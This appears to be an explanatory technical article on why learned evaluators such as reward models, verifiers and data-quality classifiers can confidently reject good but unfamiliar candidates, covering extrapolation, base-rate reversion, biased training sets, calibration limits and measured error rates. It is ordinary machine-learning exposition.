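# Learned evaluators that confidently reject unfamiliar candidates: why they can block novel outputs and how to detect it

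## What a low score can mean

A learned evaluator is a model trained on labelled examples to score new outputs, called candidates, such as proofs, programs, answers to questions or engineering designs. Candidates usually come from a generator, most often a large language model. The generator can write many attempts at a problem in the time a person needs to read one, so the evaluator judges them instead. Its scores determine which attempt a user sees and which branch of a search gets more computing time. When developers train the generator on those scores, the scores also shape its later outputs.

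Exact checks, such as running a program against a test suite or comparing a final answer with the known one, work better than learned evaluators where they exist. But *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that such checks typically need problems whose answers are available, and that many give feedback only once a solution is complete. A learned evaluator returns a score for any input, including a candidate unlike anything in its training data. A person or program acting on a score near zero assumes the candidate is bad, and often it is. But the evaluator can also give a near-zero score when its training data provides no basis for judging the candidate, so a good but unusual candidate can be discarded before anyone looks at it.

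### What the numbers stand for

It helps to distinguish reward models from verifiers, though researchers often use the terms interchangeably. A reward model scores a generator's outputs, either to train the generator or to select among them, and developers often fit it to human preferences. A verifier estimates whether a candidate is correct.

A scalar reward model attaches one number to a whole response. In the standard recipe, people pick the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model fits the Bradley-Terry formula, which *RewardUQ* (2026), a study of uncertainty in reward models, sets out as follows:

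P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here r is the score. If one response scores 2 points higher than another, the predicted chance that it is preferred is about 88%. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score would change no prediction, and training doesn't fix the overall level of scores for any prompt. A raw score of −3 is therefore low only in comparison with the scores of other responses to the same prompt.

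A verifier's score has a more definite meaning. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) built an early and influential verifier for grade-school arithmetic. They sampled 100 solutions per training problem from a generator, labelled each by whether it reached the correct final answer, and trained the verifier to output the probability that a solution was correct. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions and the system returned the top one. Because the label depends only on the final answer, a solution that reaches the right number through faulty reasoning counts as correct.

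To read a verifier's score as a frequency, one has to know the base rate, the share of good candidates in its training data. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) always trained on an even mixture of right and wrong solutions, so the base rate was one half. If only one in fifty candidates is really good, and good and bad candidates otherwise look as they did in training, a score of 0.5 learned from the even mixture corresponds to a true probability of about 0.02.

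Process reward models score each step of a solution, while outcome models judge only final answers (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). Liu and colleagues distinguish process reward models that predict whether a step is correct from those that predict the chance of reaching the right answer from that step. Developers commonly estimate that chance by having a generator finish the solution many times and counting the successes. A valid step toward an unusual solution can then get a low label only because the generator rarely completes that solution.

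In a generative adversarial network, one network produces samples and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. The discriminator's score estimates how likely a candidate is to be real, so it measures resemblance to real data more directly than quality. Some researchers use it for that purpose. For example, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) reviews a method that uses a trained discriminator to test whether an input belongs to any of the known classes.

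Finally, a general-purpose language model can act as a judge, prompted to grade a candidate or compare two without being trained for the task. The score is whatever grade the prompt asks for. Zhang and colleagues' generative verifiers are similar, but they fine-tuned a language model to answer whether a solution is correct and used the probability of "Yes" as the score. Some versions write out their reasoning first. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) sorts current evaluators into judges, scalar models and generative models. It describes scalar models as needing little compute and often strong on data like their training data, but unable to explain explicitly why one response is better than another. When a scalar model rejects a candidate, it therefore gives no reason that a person could check.

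### Two errors and how people count them

An evaluator with a cut-off for acceptance can accept a bad candidate (a false positive) or reject a good one (a false negative).

Zhang and colleagues give a clear example of a verifier accepting a wrong answer. In a math problem, Tim cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to Netflix for $10, plus Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for the pair. He saves $34. The candidate solution overlooked the word "each", priced the pair at $8 and arrived at $42, yet a conventional verifier scored it 0.999. Scoring a correct solution 0.001 would be an equally confident error in the other direction, but it would be harder to notice. Someone may use an accepted answer and find the mistake, while rejected answers are usually discarded.

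Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are right. Recall is the share of good candidates that the evaluator accepts, so every wrongful rejection lowers it. An evaluator is well calibrated if its scores match observed frequencies, so about a fifth of the candidates it scores 0.2 should be good. The usual summary of calibration, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins and averages the gap between each bin's mean predicted probability and its observed frequency, weighting bins by size. Because this pools all the candidates in a bin, the bin can look well calibrated while holding two very different sorts of candidate.

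### Unfamiliar, novel, good

A candidate is out of distribution, or unfamiliar, when it is unlike the data the evaluator was trained on. Salehi and colleagues note that machine learning models are commonly built on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data. They add that in practice models receive all kinds of input and can assign misleading confidence to inputs unlike their training data.

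Much of the surveyed work concerns classifiers with a fixed set of labels. If a network that sorts cats from dogs is shown a truck, neither label is right, so the best response is to flag the picture and decline to label it. By contrast, when an evaluator judges an unfamiliar proof, the proof is still valid or invalid. One of the two available verdicts is true, but the training data gives the evaluator no basis for picking it.

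Almost every text a reward model scores is absent from its training set, because there are so many possible texts. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that a vocabulary of V tokens (the word fragments a language model writes in) allows V^H texts of length H. With 50,000 tokens and a length of 100, that is roughly 10^470. Scoring unseen texts is mostly harmless, because a new solution to a routine problem looks much like the old ones. The problem grows as texts become less like the training data. Pan and colleagues argue that as a generator changes during training, its outputs move further from the reward model's data, and the reward model must extrapolate rather than interpolate. Liu and colleagues find that many existing reward models still struggle when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning shifts.

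Unfamiliarity is relative to the evaluator's training data, so it depends on a candidate's format as well as its ideas. A routine proof in odd notation may be far from everything in that data, while a new idea in standard notation may be close to many ordinary proofs. An unfamiliar candidate is therefore not necessarily novel in any sense that people care about, and even a novel candidate may not be good. In many fields, most unfamiliar candidates are probably bad. For example, random changes to a working program tend to break it.

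A low score can be justified if good unfamiliar candidates are rare. If only one in a hundred is good, then 0.01 is a fair score for a candidate about which nothing else is known, and an evaluator that rejects all of them will be right 99 times in a hundred. But if the evaluator was trained without such candidates, its scores are not evidence for that rate, and rejecting them all still loses the good one. The problem is that the evaluator cannot distinguish good unfamiliar candidates from bad ones, and its score hides this. A confident rejection here means a score near zero that nothing in the system marks as uncertain.

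### One number cannot carry two facts

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates two kinds of uncertainty with a coin and a word. Uncertainty about whether a fair coin will land heads or tails is aleatoric, which means it remains however much data one gathers. Someone who speaks no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but could find out from a dictionary. This uncertainty is epistemic because it comes from a lack of knowledge. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data accumulate.

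For an evaluator, aleatoric uncertainty arises when good and bad candidates look alike in the description it receives, or when the labels are noisy. Which uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on the set-up. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show that adding a feature can separate two overlapping classes, although fitting the model then takes more data. The formal definitions also vary, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) shows that machine learning researchers have used "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for several conflicting quantities. For most purposes here, it is enough to ask whether more labelled candidates of the same kind would be likely to change the score.

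A single probability doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so every bias is treated as equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both coins, since averaging over the second coin's possible biases also gives one half. Philosophers similarly distinguish the balance of evidence, which is the way it points, from its weight, which is how much of it there is.

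The gap is just as wide at the bottom of the scale. A Beta distribution is a standard way to describe a belief about an unknown success rate. It has two parameters, which behave like counts of good and bad cases, and its mean is the first divided by their sum. Take two kinds of candidate:

| | Beta(1, 49) | Beta(100, 4900) |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence, in cases | 50 | 5,000 |
| Mean | 0.020 | 0.020 |
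| Standard deviation | 0.020 | 0.002 |
| Mean after one further success | 0.039 | 0.020 |

An evaluator that reports only the mean scores both kinds 0.02, but one good example nearly doubles the first estimate and barely changes the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) calls this property resiliency, meaning that a belief with much evidence behind it moves less when new evidence arrives. The first distribution also leaves an 8% chance that the true rate is above 0.05, which the second almost rules out. Even the first estimate has 50 cases behind it, whereas a truly strange candidate may have no close relatives in the training data and still score near zero, partly because most of the training examples were bad.

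The amount of evidence behind a low score matters when a system can do more than accept or reject. If it must accept or reject on the spot, and the loss from each kind of error is fixed, the expected outcome depends only on the mean. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often argue this way, and they grant the point for forced decisions but reply that many decisions are not forced. A system can also decline to answer, ask for a label, or send some candidates to a more expensive judge, which is called routing. When any of these options is available, there is more reason to use it for a candidate scored 0.02 on thin evidence than for one scored 0.02 on thousands of cases.

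An evaluator needs at least two numbers to report both how good it estimates a response to be and how uncertain that estimate is. The models that *RewardUQ* compares output a reward r and an uncertainty u, which give an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β sets the width. Often, u is the spread of scores across several separately trained copies of the model or of its final layers. *RewardUQ* treats a comparison between two responses as confident when their intervals do not overlap, so confident errors can be counted separately from uncertain ones. Most reward models, however, output only r.

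### A worked example

In an invented example, an evaluator learns from 50,000 labelled candidates, of which 1,000 (2%) are good. A generator then produces 1,000 new candidates. Of these, 900 are of familiar kinds, and 18 of those are good, again 2%. The other 100 are unfamiliar, and 20 of those are good.

| | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (900) | 15 | 3 | 10 | 872 |
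| Unfamiliar (100) | 1 | 19 | 0 | 80 |
| All (1,000) | 16 | 22 | 10 | 952 |

The evaluator is right 968 times, an accuracy of 96.8%, but rejecting everything would score 96.2%. Recall is more informative, at 83% on familiar good candidates, 5% on unfamiliar ones and 42% overall. Of the 22 good candidates the evaluator rejects, 19 are in the unfamiliar tenth of the batch.

Calibration tests can completely miss an evaluator's mistaken rejections of unfamiliar candidates. Suppose all 974 rejected candidates received a score of 0.02, and 22 of them, or 2.3%, are good. The scores would pass almost any calibration test because they nearly match the overall rate. Splitting the candidates by familiarity shows that 0.3% of the 875 familiar ones are good, compared with 19% of the 99 unfamiliar ones.

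The example favors unfamiliar candidates by making them ten times as likely to be good as familiar ones. If only one of the 100 had been good, rejecting them in the same way would have lost at most one good candidate, and hardly anyone would call that a fault. The example also doesn't justify accepting every unfamiliar candidate. Accepting all 100 would recover the 19 good ones that were lost but let in 80 bad ones, whereas the evaluator now lets in 10 bad ones from the whole batch.

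## Why unfamiliar inputs get scores near zero

Low scores on unfamiliar candidates are a by-product of ordinary training, not the result of an explicit rule, and they can arise in several ways. The network may extrapolate a trend beyond its training data. It may fall back on the average label. Or its training set may have been built so that unusual candidates really were more likely to be bad. Distinguishing these causes matters because a remedy for one can fail to fix the others.

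In most neural evaluators the last step of the computation looks like this:

score = σ(z), with z = b + w · φ(x)

Here φ(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute from candidate x, w is a list of learned weights, and b is the bias, a learned number that is the same for every candidate. The number z is the logit. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, a logit of −3.9 gives 0.02, and a logit of −7 gives less than 0.001. So a score can be near zero because the features lower the logit, or because the features contribute almost nothing and the bias is strongly negative.

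### A trend carried past the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large class of networks becomes arbitrarily confident on inputs far enough from the training data. The proof covers networks built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero.

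1. Each ReLU unit is either on or off. For any fixed pattern of on and off, the whole network reduces to a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. The patterns cut the space of inputs into a finite number of convex regions, with one such formula in each.
2. Take an input x and multiply it by a growing factor α, which moves it outward along a ray. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions. Beyond some distance, then, the ray stays in one region for good.
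3. In that last region the logit is α(v · x) + a, where v and a are that region's weights and constant. Unless v · x happens to be exactly zero, the logit grows in size without limit as α grows.
4. The sigmoid of a number heading for minus infinity approaches 0, and that of a number heading for plus infinity approaches 1.

The sign of the slope v · x determines whether the score approaches 0 or 1. Training sets that slope using examples near the edge of the data, and there are no examples further out to correct it. Suppose an evaluator of bridge designs was trained on a few with slightly oversized spans, most of which failed. Its score would fall near the edge of the data and keep falling beyond it, so a sound design with twice the usual span might score 0.0001.

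The architecture causes this, as Hein and colleagues show by comparing it with radial basis function networks. In those networks, each training example contributes a term that shrinks toward zero with distance from the example. Far from all the examples, every term is close to zero, and the network assigns equal confidence to each class.

The theorem assumes that inputs can grow without limit, so it does not strictly apply to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues tested how much this limit protects against overconfidence by scaling up images of random noise until an ordinarily trained network was 99.9% confident about them. The median scaling factor was only 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, and between 8 and 28 for three networks trained on color images. When they forced the scaled images back into the allowed range, the networks were still more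 than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of them. Text can't be scaled up this way, because a proof is a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. The theorem therefore fits an evaluator that takes raw measurements, such as loads, lengths or energies, better than one that scores proofs.

Since 2018, many networks have adopted GELU, a smoothed relative of ReLU that is flat on one side. A network of these units generally doesn't level off on one side, even though each unit does. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained 15 small GELU networks to fit the curve x² between −3 and 3, and the outputs of 14 grew without limit in both directions. On each side, the output was dominated by the units that aren't flat in that direction.

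Layer normalization has a larger effect. It rescales the activations in a layer to a standard size, and nearly all large language models use some form of it. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that the expected output of an infinitely wide network with even one such layer stays bounded however far an input lies from the training data. For networks without one, there is always some training set that makes the output grow without limit. In the small networks they trained, outputs soon leveled off with the layer and continued the local trend without it, as the theory predicts. The guarantee depends on how training proceeds, and Ziomek and colleagues show that it no longer holds if one allows any set of weights that fits the data equally well. It also doesn't rule out a confident rejection, because a bounded logit can still be low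 enough to give a score near zero. A logit of −7, for example, gives a score under 0.001.

Errors at both ends of the scale are a sign of extrapolation. Some unfamiliar candidates score 0.0001 and others 0.9999, and increasing a single measured quantity drives the score to one extreme, where it stays. If an evaluator gives unfamiliar candidates only low scores, one of the causes below is more likely.

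### A return to the average label

A later result suggests almost the opposite. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained networks on eight datasets, seven of images and one of product reviews, and tested them on inputs increasingly unlike the training data. The outputs drifted towards a constant close to what the researchers call the optimal constant solution, the single prediction that would give the lowest average training loss if the model could not see its input.

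To measure how unfamiliar each test set was, Kang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish it from the training data. The classifier's average confidence is 0.5 if the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 if it can separate them perfectly. As this average rose, the networks' predictions moved closer to the constant. This held for three loss functions, and for both convolutional networks and transformers.

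Kang and colleagues attribute this to features that shrink as they pass through the network. During training, each layer's weights adapt to the fairly small set of directions in which the features of training examples lie. An unfamiliar input's features lie partly outside those directions, so each layer weakens the signal further. In networks trained on digits and small photographs, the features in the later layers shrank as Kang and colleagues rotated the digits further or added more noise to the photographs. Once the features have faded, only the biases determine the output. To check this, they set the features at a late layer to zero and computed the rest of the network, and the output closely matched the optimal constant.

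Kang and colleagues explain why the biases should hold the average label using a simplified network with one bias at the end. They prove that training makes this bias proportional to the sum of the labels (+1 or −1) of the examples nearest the decision boundary. If those examples have the same mix of labels as the whole training set, the bias approximates the best constant prediction. In a lopsided training set, the mix may differ. Good candidates could easily be overrepresented near the boundary, which would put the fallback score somewhat above the true average.

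One of their experiments comes close to the situation of an evaluator. The network looked at a picture and predicted a reward for each of ten possible labels, +1 for the right one and −4 for a wrong one. Nine labels in ten are wrong, so the average reward for choosing a label is −3.5. As the pictures became noisier, the predicted rewards for the labels approached −3.5, and that includes the correct label. (Kang and colleagues put this to use by adding an option to abstain.)

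The pattern has exceptions. When Kang and colleagues altered digits with an adversarial method, designed to fool the network, the outputs moved further from the constant and the features grew larger. A network that estimated people's ages from photographs reverted to the average on blurred faces, but predicted higher and higher ages on speckled ones. Kang and colleagues suspect that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. They say they can't yet predict when the pattern will hold. For evaluators of text, the evidence is even more limited. It comes from one set of reviews, from which they kept only the misclassified test examples to strengthen the shift.

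### What the average label looks like at 2%

Suppose a share p of the training examples are good, and the evaluator must give every candidate the same score c. With the usual training loss, its average loss is

−p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c)

which is lowest when c = p. The best constant is the base rate, and the corresponding logit is log(p/(1 − p)). With 2% good examples that is log(0.02/0.98), or about −3.9. An evaluator that has extracted no information whatever from a candidate will then score it 0.02, and anyone reading the score will take it for a rejection. If half the training examples had been good, the logit would have been 0 and the score 0.5, which looks like the shrug that it is.

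Most unfamiliar candidates keep some recognizable features. For example, a good candidate's features might, at full strength, add 6.9 to the logit, enough to raise its score from 0.02 to 0.95. The table shows its score as those features weaken, and the score the same features would have produced after training on a balanced set.

| Share of the feature term that survives | Score, 2% of training examples good | Score, 50% good |
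|---|---|---|
| All | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Half | 0.39 | 0.97 |
| A tenth | 0.04 | 0.67 |
| None | 0.02 | 0.50 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, losing half of the feature term is enough to get the candidate rejected in the first case. In the second case, its score never falls below the cut-off. Balanced training doesn't make the evaluator better at judging unfamiliar candidates, though, and 0.5 is far too high a score if few of them are good. But it does make the evaluator's ignorance easier to recognize, because a score of 0.5 favors neither acceptance nor rejection, while the evaluator also gives 0.02 to ordinary candidates that it has good grounds to reject.

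Calibration tests would miss this, as in the earlier worked example. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a practitioner's handbook, Roitman (2026) notes that a model which always predicts the base rate is perfectly calibrated but completely uninformative. In this example, its Brier score, the average squared gap between prediction and outcome, would be 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196, which looks excellent if you ignore how rare good candidates are.

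The relevant base rate is the share of good examples after the loss function's weighting. If only 2% of the training examples are good but each is weighted 49 times as heavily as a bad one, the best constant prediction is 0.5. For a verifier trained on a generator's own attempts, the base rate is the generator's success rate, which varies by kind of problem. If a problem resembles the training data but the approach does not, the verifier would plausibly give a score near the success rate for problems of that kind. Its scores would then be lowest on problems where the generator has mostly failed, which is where a new approach would be most valuable.

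Training a reward model on pairwise comparisons does not fix the overall level of its scores, so the model has no base rate to return to. The score of an unfamiliar response would drift toward whatever level the model's biases produce.

Reversion is fairly easy to recognize. The scores of unfamiliar candidates cluster near the share of good examples in the training set, and nonsense such as a shuffled proof scores about the same. Retraining with a different share of good examples should move the cluster to the new share.

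### When networks extrapolate and when they fall back

Hein and colleagues found that confidence rises without limit far from the data, while Kang and colleagues found that it falls towards the average. Rocha and colleagues argue that each finding holds under different conditions. A network with few inputs, no normalization and an unbounded output will diverge. A network with high-dimensional inputs, normalization layers or an output confined between 0 and 1 will tend to settle on a constant.

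This is a useful rule of thumb, but two of the conditions matter little for an evaluator. A sigmoid keeps the score between 0 and 1, but its input, the logit, can still go to minus infinity, which is how a confident rejection arises in Hein and colleagues' proof. Kang and colleagues compared networks with and without normalization and saw similar trends in both. Normalization may well prevent divergence, as Ziomek and colleagues' theorem suggests, but a network's predictions can revert to the average without it.

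Hein and colleagues measured both effects. Their digit classifier had an average confidence of 0.99 on digits, 0.65 on pictures of clothing and 0.46 on random noise. With ten classes, complete reversion would have meant a confidence of 0.10, so the network had reverted partway. Yet scaling the typical noise image by only 1.5 was enough to raise the confidence to 0.999.

The size of the features is probably a better guide. They grow when an input has more of something the network already responds to, and the logit moves further in the same direction. They shrink when something else replaces familiar content, and the logit returns towards the bias. The aging faces fit this reading, because the speckles added more of a texture that the network had learned to use, and the features did grow. By the same reasoning, an extremely long proof could score well below the base rate if the evaluator has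 learned to give longer proofs lower scores. A proof that uses a method absent from the training data would be more likely to score near the base rate.

Rocha and colleagues consider the fallback to a constant more dangerous in some respects than a visibly extreme output, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion. That seems right for an evaluator with a low base rate. A reviewer might question a score of 0.0000001 but is less likely to question 0.02, since most candidates get that score.

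### Training sets in which "different" means "bad"

In the cases so far, the network lacked information about unfamiliar candidates and guessed their scores badly. It can also reject unfamiliar candidates because it was trained on labels that mark them as bad. In that case, a better network would just reject them more reliably.

People mostly collect and publish successes, so developers training a classifier can easily find good examples but few bad ones. The good examples often come from a narrow range of sources. For bad examples, developers commonly use random, synthetic or unlabeled material. The good examples then share a style, period or method that the other material lacks, so being unlike the good examples becomes a valid predictor of "bad" in the training data.

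An invented case with a single feature shows how strong the effect can be. Let the good examples follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and let the negatives, being a mixed bag, follow one centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 5. Train on equal numbers of each. The best possible classifier gives these scores:

| Distance from the center of the good examples | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
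|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 0.002 |

A good candidate of a new kind, at distance 4, scores 0.002 because the classifier has correctly learned that nearly all training examples at that distance were negatives. It isn't extrapolating, since the training set contains plenty of negatives there. Reversion to the base rate can't explain the score either, because that rate was one half.

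#### Filters for web text

Companies that train language models use classifiers like this to pick documents out of web crawls. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, studied the standard recipe. A simple classifier learns to separate a small, curated set of documents from an equal number of ordinary web pages, and developers keep the pages it scores highest. If p_HQ and p_LQ are the densities of curated and ordinary documents around a document x, the ideal score is

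s(x) = p_HQ(x) / (p_HQ(x) + p_LQ(x))

This "quality score" is high when a document is more likely to appear in the curated set than in the crawl, and the formula doesn't include quality itself. An excellent essay that is rare in both can get any score, depending on which density falls faster as documents become more unusual. Because the crawl is much broader than the curated set, its density will usually be higher for such an essay, which will then score low.

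Some of the curated documents score poorly. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted one curated set into tenths by score and trained language models on increasingly selective subsets of the web. The models kept improving at predicting the top tenth of the curated set but became sharply worse at predicting the bottom tenth, although the recipe treats every document in that set as good. The researchers think this mostly helps, because curated documents that resemble the crawl are more likely to be poor and the top tenth is closer to common benchmarks. But they concluded from their tests that these filters capture something closer to similarity in style or subject than to quality. When they used a collection of mathematical web pages as the curated set, filtering too strictly lowered the trained model's benchmark accuracy, perhaps because the selection had become too specialized.

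The negative examples in the training set matter just as much. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) compares two sources of negatives for a filter of this kind. A filter trained with random web pages as negatives learns to spot advertisements, menus, broken formatting and spam. The other source is pages between the 50th and 75th percentiles of an earlier filter's scores, which are fluent but of little use, so the filter has to learn a finer distinction. These harder negatives improved the results. A page's score can evidently change with the choice of negatives, even if the page and the definition of "good" stay the same. The comparison didn't look at good documents of unfamiliar kinds, so we don't know whether harder negatives would raise their scores.

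#### Crystals that nobody has made yet

In materials science, a missed candidate is an obvious loss. Computers can propose vast numbers of hypothetical crystals, and chemists want to know which ones a laboratory could make. Databases record crystals that have been made, but hardly any record proven failures. *Synthesizability Prediction of Crystalline Structures with Structure-Aware Feature Learning and Uncertainty Quantification* (Ebrahimzadeh, Sharif and Banad, 2025) presents SyntheFormer, a classifier built from 129,473 crystal structures, of which experimenters had made 44,541. The other 84,932 are unlabeled, since some may be impossible to make and others have not been made yet. Machine learning researchers call training on such data positive-unlabeled learning.

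Methods of this type try to allow for good examples among the unlabeled ones, but the labels still record what chemists have done, not what they could do. Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues expected labels to bias the network towards the historical pattern of discoveries, so they had it learn its features without them. They trained it on data up to August 2018, 49.8% of which were positive, and tested it on data from 2019 to 2025, only 1.02% of which were positive.

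Among those later crystals, SyntheFormer ranked a confirmed one above an unconfirmed one about 73.5% of the time, where chance would give 50%. With cut-offs tuned to miss as few confirmed crystals as possible, it caught 97.6% of them. It also gave scores of 0.961 and 0.753 to two crystals that were unlabeled when Ebrahimzadeh and colleagues assembled the data and that chemists later reported making. So an unlabeled candidate can still score high, at least when it has enough in common with past successes. Because the training set was almost balanced, the base rate alone can't explain a very low score from this model.

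Finding out what such classifiers miss is harder. *SynCoTrain* (2024), which describes another one, notes that researchers normally judge them by recall on the known positives. The paper tested this practice on stability, a substitute property for which every label was available, and found that recall on the labeled examples came close to the true recall. That is reassuring as long as the known positives resemble the unknown ones. If chemists have explored some families of crystal and neglected others, recall measured on their successes leaves out the neglected families.

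When an evaluator has this problem, its scores keep falling as candidates get further from the collection of good examples, and they drop below the base rate. This happens in every direction and to good and bad candidates alike, so even a good example from another source gets a low score. Changing the ratio of good to bad examples in training shifts all the scores together and roughly preserves their order, but changing where the bad examples come from alters the order.

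### Whether newer models are better calibrated

Much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from older networks, and some recent ones behave differently. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three established image classifiers with three they call current-generation, which were pretrained extensively on large image collections. On familiar test images, the newer models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their scores implied. On a fresh set of similar images, the newer models' expected calibration error fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' error rose by 0.016 to 0.051.

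The improvement was partly luck. Hekler and colleagues explain that unfamiliar images raised confidence relative to accuracy in all the models, though less in the newer ones. The newer models started out underconfident, so the two errors partly canceled.

This robustness also failed to carry over to medical images. After Hekler and colleagues adapted the models to a set of skin photographs, calibration again got worse as the images became more distorted, in both new and old designs. They attribute the earlier robustness to pretraining on huge amounts of similar data. An evaluator for proofs or designs is often built like the medical models. It is a large general network adapted with a modest number of specialized labels, and it is then used to score inputs that its pretraining may hardly have covered. Other recent work still treats overconfidence under shift as the normal case. For example,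 *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new way of training image classifiers to reduce it.

All of these are studies of image classifiers, and they average over whole test sets, which can hide errors on a small unfamiliar group.

### Why temperature scaling does not help

The most common repair for miscalibrated scores is temperature scaling. Developers divide every logit by one number T, chosen to make the scores match observed frequencies on a held-out set. This takes little compute and often works well on familiar data. In Hekler and colleagues' tests, it cut one newer model's calibration error from 0.094 to 0.016.

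Temperature scaling can do very little for a wrongly rejected candidate. It divides all the logits by the same positive number, which leaves them in the same order. If a good proof scored 0.021 and a bad one 0.024, the good one stays behind at every temperature. Dividing also keeps the sign of each logit, so no verdict changes at a cut-off of 0.5. More flexible methods, such as isotonic regression, which fits any non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones, can't move the good proof ahead of the bad one either. No correction that uses only the score can separate the familiar and unfamiliar rejects in the earlier worked example, because they all scored 0.02.

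The held-out set is also a problem because it normally contains familiar candidates. If the evaluator is underconfident on those, as the newer image models were, the best temperature is below 1, which spreads the scores further apart. Rescaling then makes scores more accurate for the held-out candidates but more extreme for unfamiliar ones. At T = 0.7, the fallback score of 0.02 becomes 0.004.

Hekler and colleagues observed similar damage when they fitted temperatures on ordinary photographs and tested on photographs corrupted at five levels of severity. For one of the newer models, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 0.018 at the fourth level and by 0.034 at the fifth, compared with unscaled scores. Hein and colleagues point out that where a network extrapolates, rescaling can't stop the confidence from approaching 100% as the input moves farther out. A temperature of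 10 only means that the input has to lie roughly ten times as far out before the score is equally extreme.

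## Which evaluators reject too much and which accept too much

Training an evaluator on too few good examples, or on too narrow a range of them, can make it reject unfamiliar candidates. But many evaluators accept too much instead, and two built on similar language models for similar tasks can have opposite faults.

Whether an evaluator accepts too much or rejects too much can depend on the cut-off alone. Raising the cut-off makes it reject more bad candidates, but also more good ones. Its rates of wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection therefore describe it only at one cut-off and on one set of candidates.

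### Measured rates in both directions

El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, estimated the error rates of several existing reward models to correct for them when training a generator. For math, they set aside 20% of the training problems (about 1,494) in GSM8K, the grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues used for their verifier. They left half of the correct answers unchanged and changed numbers in the rest to make them wrong. They then converted each reward model's scores to accept or reject and counted the mistakes.

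AceMath-7B-RM, Nvidia's reward model for math, accepted only 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the right ones. A reward model based on Llama 3.1 accepted 21.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 32.4% of the right ones. With about 747 answers of each kind, the margin of error on the 39.2% is only three or four points.

The design of the test affects these error rates more than chance does. The wrong answers were synthetic, and changing a number often leaves a visible inconsistency. A generator's own mistakes can be more coherent, so AceMath-7B-RM might accept more than 2.0% of those. The balance between rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones also depends on where El Mansouri and colleagues set the cut-off.

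The reward model rejected two in five right answers. Difficulty is an unlikely reason, because grade-school problems should be easy for a specialized math model. The right answers apparently came from the dataset, and their style may have been unfamiliar to the reward model if it had learned mainly from solutions written by language models. El Mansouri and colleagues did not test that explanation, and a strict cut-off could also have caused the rejections.

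Two other works give comparable figures. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) lists error rates for five models that judge individual reasoning steps. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in the automatic checks that developers use to train language models.

| Evaluator | What it judged | Right ones rejected | Wrong ones accepted | Source |
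|---|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B-RM | Grade-school math answers | 39.2% | 2.0% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| Llama-based reward model | Grade-school math answers | 32.4% | 21.6% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Programs | 23.3% | 53% | El Mansouri and colleagues |
| GenPRM-7B | Reasoning steps | 47.8% | 26.1% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| GPT-4o | Reasoning steps | 17.1% | 41.8% | Agrawal and colleagues |
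| ThinkPRM-7B | Reasoning steps | 16.7% | 49.1% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | Reasoning steps | 4.6% | 69.3% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| ReasonEval-7B | Reasoning steps | 4.5% | 78.8% | Agrawal and colleagues |
| A language-model verifier | Harder math answers | 16.2% | 33.6% | Gupta and Joshi |
| A rule-based checker | Harder math answers | 10.4% | 0% | Gupta and Joshi |

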